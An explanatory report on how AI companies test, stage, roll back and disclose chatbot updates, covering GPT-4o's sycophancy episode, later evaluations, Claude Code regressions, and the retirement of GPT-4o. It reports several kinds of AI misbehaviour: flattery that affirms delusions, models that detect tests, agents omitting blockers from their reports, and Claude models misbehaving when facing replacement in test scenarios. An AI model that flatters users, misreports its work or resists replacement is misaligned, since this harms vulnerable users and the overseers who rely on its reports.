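A rollback fixes a fault only to the extent that the earlier version lacks it, and OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to help it decide how far back to go. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Such conversations continued through the spring and summer, which suggests that withdrawing HH could not have solved the whole problem, although the cases don't prove that any one version caused a crisis.

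### Why an A/B test can approve a harmful update

HH's success with users was weak evidence that it was safe. Suppose OpenAI gives the old version to 10,000 users and the new one to another 10,000. Each person rates one answer, and approval is 50% for the old version and 53% for the new one.

Statisticians judge whether chance could explain the rise by comparing it with its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by luck. Here the standard error is √(0.50 × 0.50 / 10,000 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the rise is about four standard errors. By convention, two are usually enough to treat a difference as real, so the product team can be very confident that users like the new version more.

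Suppose the new version also doubles the number of users who show signs of a serious harm. If the starting rate is 0.07%, the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania, the old group would have 7 such users and the new group 14. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so the difference has a standard error of √(7 + 14), or about 4.6, and seven extra cases are only about 1.5 standard errors. A team that required a difference of two standard errors would miss the doubling about two times in three.

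Even this assumes that someone is counting such cases, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The results would have shown all 14 people only as users who did or did not come back. At 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave that month, the same doubling would affect another 350,000 people.

Counting cases is also difficult. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that found every real case but wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would report about 17 people in the old group and 24 in the new one, and the difference would shrink to 1.1 standard errors.

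A larger test would help. With 100,000 users in each group and no false alarms, the counts would be 70 and 140, a difference of nearly five standard errors. But about 70 more people would experience the harm during the test, and a gradual release has the same drawback. This is a strong reason to test for rare harms offline, where a simulated user can have the dangerous conversation instead.

High usage can even be a warning sign. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Return visits were one of the measures on which HH won, but given this result, a rise in daily visits alone is not evidence that an update is good for people.

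### What became of the promised reforms

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it tested and approved updates. Readers can check some of those promises against its later system cards, but the cards report test results and seldom describe the argument over whether to release.

The most specific promise was to add tests for sycophancy to the release process. OpenAI reported such a test with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o model scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also sampled real answers during early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This testing was better than in April, when the A/B test had measured only what users liked.

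OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes the result harder to interpret. A model can learn to avoid phrases that a grader counts as flattery while still telling people what they want to hear. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction in obvious sycophancy but warns that people who learn to hide their flattery become more dangerous flatterers. The results from real conversations partly address this concern, unless the grader that scored them missed the same kinds of flattery as the one used in training.

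Sycophancy then became less prominent in OpenAI's reports. It has no heading on the contents pages of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) or *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 update to everyday ChatGPT. It also has no heading in the safety, health or alignment chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card from September. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers of these cards cannot follow a sycophancy score from one update to the next. The outside comparison of chatbots mentioned above put GPT-5.4 in the middle of the range, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most.

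Emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on or attachment to the chatbot, has received steadier attention. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add both emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for future releases. The table shows the results for four releases, scored as the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy in deliberately difficult conversations.

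| Release | Emotional reliance, previous version → new | Mental health, previous version → new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.986 → 0.945 | 0.944 → 0.883 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.985 → 0.981 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, August 2026 | 0.989 → 0.961 | 0.991 → 0.981 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because OpenAI keeps changing the tests. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The next card, published sixteen days later, reported 0.688 for the same version. OpenAI tested the two 2026 releases with a newer kind of test, in which a simulated user responds to what the chatbot says and steers a long conversation towards situations the chatbot might handle badly.

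The first row also shows that a model with a good sycophancy score can still have other serious problems. OpenAI ran the reliance and mental health tests on the August version after its release, because they did not exist when it launched. GPT-5 had just done well on sycophancy, yet about half of the August version's answers in the reliance test broke the company's policy, as did nearly three quarters in the mental health test. The test conversations were unusually hard, and OpenAI had said at launch that it was still working out how to measure these problems. Still, four months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI was again running a default model with a serious weakness that its release tests could not detect.

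### Whether bad behaviour now blocks a release

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, even if users liked the update. It said it would do so even when it had only imperfect measurements or testers' opinions to go on. The promise soon applied to GPT-5.1 Instant, whose share of policy-breaking answers in the reliance evaluation rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. Measurements in the A/B test also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) called the change a "slight regression". OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate.

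In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models again. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a change OpenAI reported as statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing online experiments in which it had not seen an increase in bad responses, and said it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

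In August 2026, OpenAI gave reassuring results from live users more weight than a measured decline, much as it had given such results more weight than expert testers' concerns in April 2025. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5.1 card that A/B measurements of such rare events have "wide error bars", so an experiment may show no increase only because it was too small. OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error with its claim about the August experiments.

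Unlike in April, OpenAI was looking for the harm in its live data, and it published the bad result. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on self-harm than the version ChatGPT used in May, which scored 0.852, and the update brought large gains in health advice and factual accuracy. A sensible reviewer could have approved it. But a blocking evaluation needs a minimum score, set in advance, below which the company won't release the model. Neither card gives one for emotional reliance or self-harm, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model passed those tests or managers decided to overlook the results.

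OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. They mainly test whether agents working autonomously break rules or exceed their authority. OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's hacking ability and an earlier security incident. The card also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for users under 18, including the one on emotional reliance.

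GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026 for professional work, has a more mixed record. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also made both new models more cautious about high-risk requests after finding they were easier to jailbreak. So a bad test result can lead OpenAI to change a model before release, at least when the result concerns misuse.

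### Trials, expert judgment and the Model Spec

OpenAI promised to give spot checks more weight in its final decisions. Outsiders can't see whether it does, but it has made expert judgment easier to defend by having psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 answers for the October 2025 update. OpenAI reported that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and 42% fewer in those where users showed emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which is a good reason not to let one person's impression decide a release.

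OpenAI could use the same approach for personality. In April 2025, the Model Behavior team could have compared 200 pairs of answers, without knowing which came from HH, and marked the more flattering one in each pair. This would have taken a few people perhaps a day, and the team would have had a count of how often HH's answer was the more flattering, rather than only an impression that it "felt off". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe check, and a number would have made it harder to overrule.

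The company also said it would sometimes let users opt in to an "alpha" phase to try an update early. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. This feedback is useful, but partners testing a model on their own work are unlikely to discover how it responds to a lonely person. Alpha volunteers could also be unrepresentative, since people who sign up to test ChatGPT probably already like it.

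OpenAI has made the most progress on its promise of better offline tests. Besides using simulated users, it now takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the candidate model write a new final answer to each. This lets it study rare faults without exposing users to them. For example, OpenAI estimated before launch that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers would potentially break its harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place. The method is still experimental and sometimes gives biased estimates. Because it replaces only the last answer, it also cannot show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had been replying from the start, so it could miss a slow slide into delusion.

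In September 2026 OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark it developed with more than 80 mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). The benchmark covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. The *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) card, published two weeks later, includes the benchmark among the tests for a routine update.

OpenAI also promised in its first statement to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would improve on counting clicks only if the company measures satisfaction well. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on them. Asking people a month later whether ChatGPT's advice had been good would be slower and more expensive, but it would better measure the long-term satisfaction OpenAI says it wants.

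OpenAI promised to disclose even subtle updates and their known limitations. It now publishes safety cards for some routine updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety*.

Finally, OpenAI said it would improve its tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. In October 2025 it made several of the Spec's goals more explicit, including that ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be connected to mental distress. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had removed much of the detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions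 don't cover.

HH would clearly have fallen short of the new Spec's standards for honesty and care, and a reviewer would not have needed a rule about flattery to say so. But staff can more easily score whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure than whether it shows care. If OpenAI wants broad values to stop a bad update, it still has to turn them into specific tests and decide what counts as failing.

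### Could OpenAI have known before release?

OpenAI's best defence is that some faults appear only in real use. Its staff cannot anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people will say to a chatbot, and the OpenAI postmortem says that this use helps the company find subtle problems with tone and style. It also says that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. Both points are plausible, and it would be very hard to find a delusion that develops over weeks of conversation by running short tests.

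Users noticed HH's flattery at once, in single answers to ordinary questions, and the Model Behavior team had already noticed it. Altman had received worrying emails from users in March. Concern about the underlying cause was much older. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had studied how emotionally vulnerable people used its technology in 2020. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI could not have predicted every consequence of releasing HH, but it had enough warning to delay the release for a few days and test for sycophancy.

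The defence has also weakened as offline testing has improved. Before release, OpenAI replayed past conversations using a candidate model and found a kind of misbehaviour it called "calculator hacking", according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). Outsiders can now run large tests too. For a report in August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. It found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less obvious ones, such as role-play about suicide.

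The defence is stronger now that models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor. If a chatbot behaves better in a test than it does with real users, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading for this reason. Replaying real conversations may help, since OpenAI found that doing so made models less likely to detect a test.

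## Gradual release, monitoring and rollback

When an update could fail in ways that its tests don't cover, a company can limit the damage by releasing it to a few people first. The company then expands the release if nothing goes wrong, or restores the old version if something does. This works only if staff monitor the right signals for long enough and can reverse the update quickly.

### How a staged release works

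Software companies commonly release updates in stages. In a hypothetical release, a company might give an update to 1% of its users for a day, 10% for two days, half for three days, and then everyone. At each stage, staff compare users who have the update with users who don't. Engineers call the first small group a "canary". According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic deploys changes to such groups before releasing them more widely.

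Companies also stage releases by type of customer. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned wider access within days. On 29 October it made GPT-6 less flattering and more concise for free users and users on its cheap Go plan, but did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Staff learn less from this than from a release to a random sample of users, because free and paying customers use ChatGPT differently. A rise in complaints among free users, for example, could come from the update or from the start of the school term.

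The observation period has to be longer than the time a fault takes to appear. A broken safety filter may show up within an hour, but a model's gradual encouragement of a delusion may take weeks to appear. OpenAI watched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for two days before deciding to withdraw it. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had fixes for a group of faults in place by 12 September 2025 and closed the incident on the 17th.

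Some warning signals are automatic, such as error rates, response times and the share of conversations that a safety classifier flags. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, so staff had little reason to expect a safety problem. Other signals come from users, through thumbs-down clicks, bug reports and angry posts. These are slower and noisier, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Staff should decide in advance how large a change in each signal will stop the release, or they may have to argue about it while the update spreads.

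To roll back, a company needs a working copy of the old version, including its system prompt, classifiers and settings, as well as enough computers to run it for all its users. The old version must also be able to continue conversations that began on the new one. A rollback cannot reverse the effects of advice that people have already followed or code that an agent has written.

### Three changes to Claude Code

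Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Like a chatbot, it combines a model with a system prompt and other software, and Anthropic can test, stage and reverse changes to it in much the same way. In March and April 2026, three changes made it worse. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic explained the causes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The model's weights had not changed, and the API was unaffected.

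The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic had set it to high in February for its Opus 4.6 model, and some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made the change on 4 March and explained its reasons in a message inside the program.

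So the tests detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic thought it was small enough to accept. Averaging may have made the loss look smaller than it felt to users. If nine tasks in ten turn out the same at either setting, and success on the tenth falls from 60% to 30%, the overall score drops by only three points, even though the tenth task may be the difficult bug a programmer most needs help with.

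Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find by adding startup notices and a selector, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change, which contained a bug, began on 26 March. Anthropic started deleting the model's old reasoning from long Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour, to make returning to them cheaper and faster. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores a temporary copy of the recently processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next reply cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, that copy is gone and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude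 Code team explained in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* that, in a very long session, this could use up a significant part of a user's usage allowance.

The program should have deleted the reasoning once, but it deleted all but the latest block at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and picked odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

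This change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual pieces of code, tests of the whole program, automated verification and everyday use by staff. These checks missed the bug partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the related code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

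Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a note on Anthropic's post, that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. Cases that are rare in tests may be common in real use. Before releasing the change, Anthropic could have checked how often people returned to idle sessions.

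The third change was a length limit. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline in the evaluations, and Anthropic released the limit with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, staff used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

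A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose Claude Code completes 70% of tasks without the limit and 67% with it. If each version attempts a different set of 500 tasks, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a real decline is hard to tell from chance. Each version would need about 1,900 tasks for the drop to reach two standard errors. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, but won't reveal the drop if a 100-word answer is enough for those tasks.

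According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after the announced reversal. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not the word limit Anthropic described, so Anthropic may have removed the limit and left other instructions in place.

All three changes reduced the amount of text the model had to write or process, and some users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* linked such changes to a shortage of computing power across the industry. Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that it made the first two changes mainly because responses were slow. Whatever the motive, such changes are easy to approve too readily, because a company can measure savings in computing power at once, while evidence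 of worse answers may take weeks to accumulate.

### The controls Anthropic promised

Anthropic said that it would make several changes to how it tests and releases Claude Code:

- More staff will use the same version as the public, instead of a version for testing new features.
- Its automated code reviewer will have access to more of the related code.
- Every system prompt change will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and staff will keep testing the effect of each line.
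- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- A change meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that could make the model less intelligent will get broader evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", during which staff watch for problems.

These controls address the faults fairly well, but the last one applies only if staff realise that a change could affect intelligence. The caching change was supposed to affect only speed and cost, so the last control might not have covered it. It would be safer to release every change gradually and reserve the longer observation periods for risky ones. Anthropic did not say how long a soak period would last or how large a drop would stop a release.

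### Why faults take so long to trace

The time from release to reversal varies widely. In the shortest case here, xAI's faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

| Change | Released | Reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
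| Claude Code: caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | About 4 days |
| Grok: faulty instructions | 7 July 2025 | Chatbot disabled 8 July | 16 hours |

Users could see what was wrong with GPT-4o and Grok from a single answer. It is harder to notice that a coding agent has become slightly less capable, because even a good one sometimes fails. The length limit lasted only four days, but by then Anthropic was already looking for the cause of the earlier complaints.

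Overlapping changes also make it harder to tell which one caused a problem. Anthropic restored high reasoning effort on 7 April, but the caching bug remained for another three days. Some users would therefore have kept complaining after the fix, and an engineer could have wrongly concluded that reasoning effort had not been the problem. Anthropic then introduced the length limit on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who noticed a decline had good reason to blame the new model.

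Partial rollouts protect most users, but they can hide a fault in the overall figures. Suppose 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a fault raises that to 20% in the 1% of sessions it affects. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.18%, which could pass for ordinary variation. Staff can see the jump to 20% only if they record which version, settings and server produced each answer, and compare complaint rates across them.

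Anthropic had run into both problems in 2025. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error worse, and it peaked two days later, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The system tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

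Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, which protects users' privacy but gives engineers fewer examples to help them reproduce a fault. A workaround for another problem had also hidden one of the bugs since December 2024. Anthropic exposed this deeper bug when it removed the workaround, thinking it had fixed the cause of the other problem.

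After that episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. Seven months later, users again noticed a decline that its evaluations had missed. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so evaluations of the API alone would not have caught them. To catch such faults, a company has to test the whole product as customers use it, including sessions they leave overnight.

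Outsiders can help with this. InfoQ reported that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first. The symptoms she described fit Anthropic's explanation, though not all her claims do. Anthropic could monitor the same pattern after each release by counting how often Claude Code reads the relevant files before changing them.

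### The removal and return of GPT-4o

A company can reverse most updates, but users can't bring back a model that the company has removed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it abruptly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the resulting #Keep4o campaign, found that opposition came mainly from people who had built GPT-4o into their work and people who had become attached to it as a companion. The loss of choice helped turn their complaints into a protest about fairness and autonomy.

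OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that it had given newer models more personality and creative ability, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI's percentage included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, it understated the model's popularity among people who could choose it.

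Business customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone else's existing conversations continued on newer models, so people who thought of GPT-4o as a companion got answers from a newer model when they returned to an old conversation.

Users objected to how OpenAI handled the removal as well as to the removal itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified tens of thousands of posts from the campaign, and the largest group, about 30%, concerned either people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. Users also discussed the notice period, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready, all of which a company can improve without keeping an old model forever.

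### How much notice users get now

Developers who use models through an API get firmer promises of notice than people who use ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set minimum notice periods, which are listed below with OpenAI's recent practice in ChatGPT.

| Service | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI API, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
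| OpenAI API, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT, recent retirements | From 15 to about 90 days |

OpenAI can retire an API model faster than usual for safety or compliance reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also included a promise to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but OpenAI had removed that promise by November.

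OpenAI does not seem to have kept to its six-month minimum for GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would remove the model's two remaining main snapshots from the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. It gave no safety or compliance reason in the announcement. At least one user complained in a thread on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

In 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3. Paying subscribers could keep using GPT-5.3 for three months after its replacement in May, according to Quartz (2026). On 23 November, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol from everyday chat, less than five months after first offering the model to paying subscribers, according to Releasebot. Thirty days is enough to try a new chatbot, but short for a school or clinic that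 has to test one and retrain its staff. Administrators can turn on older models during a transition, but only those that OpenAI still offers, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Anthropic's notice periods have moved closer to its minimum. In June 2025 it gave more than six months' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, but since December 2025 every retirement date it has set has fallen 60 to 62 days after the announcement. It also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so developers can plan before the formal notice arrives. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude set their own retirement dates.

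### Whether to keep an older, less safe model

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists several drawbacks of retiring old models. Retirement takes away models that some users find especially useful and prevents researchers from comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have interests of their own.

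The main obstacle to keeping old models available is cost, which Anthropic says grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Storing weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic has promised to preserve those of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

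The case for withdrawing GPT-4o rests on safety. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, in a passage Willison quoted, that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In OpenAI's tests that October, an updated GPT-5 handled difficult conversations about mental health better than GPT-4o did. A company that keeps offering the older model after such a result knowingly exposes some people to greater risk.

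One critic went further and treated the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence against the model, arguing that it had become so good at pleasing people that it had led them to resist its retirement, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. That may be true of some users, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) likewise interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment. But people also campaign to save useful services such as libraries and bus routes, and the earlier study of #Keep4o found that many users had practical reasons. Treating every protest as a symptom would mean dismissing even the good reasons users give for keeping a model.

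Removing a model overnight can also do harm. Willison noted that people who already relied on GPT-4o for advice about their lives could experience its disappearance as a loss. Those who find the loss hardest may well be the people most at risk from the model.

OpenAI already had a partial compromise, a router that passed sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant. A novelist could keep GPT-4o for her dialogue while a safer model answered if she mentioned suicide. But the router had to recognise the danger, which is hardest when a delusion develops slowly. For a model with this kind of fault, it makes sense to combine such routing with a fixed retirement date two or three months away, and to withdraw the model at once only if the safeguards fail or the danger is severe.

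OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's retirement to low use and better replacements, not safety, and left the model in the API for another eleven months. Developers may use it mostly for tasks such as sorting documents, where flattery does little harm, but they could also build a companion app with it.

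## What companies disclose about updates

Users notice when a company retires a model, because it disappears from the menu. But a company can also keep a model on the menu and change it without telling anyone. Outsiders then have to run their own tests or rely on what the company publishes, mainly release notes, system cards, system prompts and postmortems.

### Release notes

Release notes, or changelogs, are a company's running list of dated changes to its products. They are quick to write, so they can cover small updates that would never get a system card. They are much better at recording new models than at describing how existing ones have changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI companies in 2026 and found that eight kept a public changelog. Fewer than half of the nine described changes in existing models' behaviour, though the paper gives the number as four in one place and three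 in another. Only two flagged changes relevant to safety, such as a looser filter, and only two offered a changelog that software could read automatically.

Developers and chatbot users often get separate notes. Of the seven companies that ran both an API and a comparable chatbot, only Mistral put changes to the chatbot in its changelog for developers. OpenAI has separate notes for ChatGPT, but their wording can be vague. A teacher who read in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 Instant had better "response style and quality" could not tell whether her lesson plans would get longer or shorter, or change in tone. A useful note would give the direction and rough size of the change, for example that answers are about a fifth shorter and contain fewer lists.

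Companies may not know enough to write such a note. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said this in partial defence of thin release notes in August 2024, in a comment that Willison quoted. Sanders wrote that training models can be "more discovery than invention", and that OpenAI did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story". This worry is reasonable, but it justifies modest notes better than empty ones. OpenAI now compares old and new versions on a long list of tests before many releases, so it could publish the largest differences and add that there may be others.

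### System cards and their addenda

System cards contain measurements, which are rare in release notes. When a company publishes a card or an addendum for an update, readers can compare the new version's scores with the old one's. Outsiders know from such a comparison that GPT-5.1 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance.

But the company chooses the tests and can drop one from the next card, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score. It also decides how much space each subject gets. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28 pages on monitorability, or how well people and software can catch the model misbehaving, partly by reading its reasoning. It has about one page on invented facts. This balance makes sense for a model that works alone for hours, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a drug dose might prefer more on invented facts and less on monitorability.

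Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI edited the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing it, and recorded the edits in a dated log. Without such a log, a researcher who quotes a score from a card may later find a different number there and not know why.

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, it disclosed that the update had made one behaviour worse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asks for the total of twelve monthly expense reports, for example, might get a figure that covers only eleven, without being told that one is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this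 problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI also said that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Businesses that build their own agents on the API can't assume they have the same protection, but they now know to write similar instructions and check for missing files. The announcement puts safety sixth of seven headings, after professional documents, computer use and coding, which is normal for a product launch. The disclosure is still far more useful than a promise of better quality because it identifies the fault, the tests that found it and a partial remedy.

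### Published prompts and postmortems

A published system prompt is the most exact form of disclosure, since anyone can compare two versions line by line, as Willison did with Claude's instructions on copyright. But the text doesn't show how a new instruction changed the model's behaviour. An outsider who read the length limit in Claude Code's prompt, for example, could only have guessed whether it did any harm.

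Readers also can't learn anything about retraining from a prompt, or check whether the published text is complete or current. Publishing prompts doesn't prevent bad ones from reaching users either. xAI released its faulty Grok update less than two months after promising to publish the chatbot's prompts.

Postmortems explain how a bad update got through, which the other documents usually leave out. OpenAI disclosed in its postmortem that testers had felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic disclosed in its own that a caching bug had passed several kinds of review. But companies can write postmortems only about failures they know of, and often write them because users have complained, so the number of postmortems doesn't measure how often updates go wrong. Companies are also describing their own mistakes, which may be why OpenAI's account of the testers' objections was milder than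 its employees' account.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published their Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to measure how well all this material lets outsiders track changes. Its 29 questions for companies that offer their own models cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Most answers earn one point or none, but a few, such as the length of notice before retirement, can earn up to three. The maximum total is 37. Seven services that host other companies' models got four separate questions.

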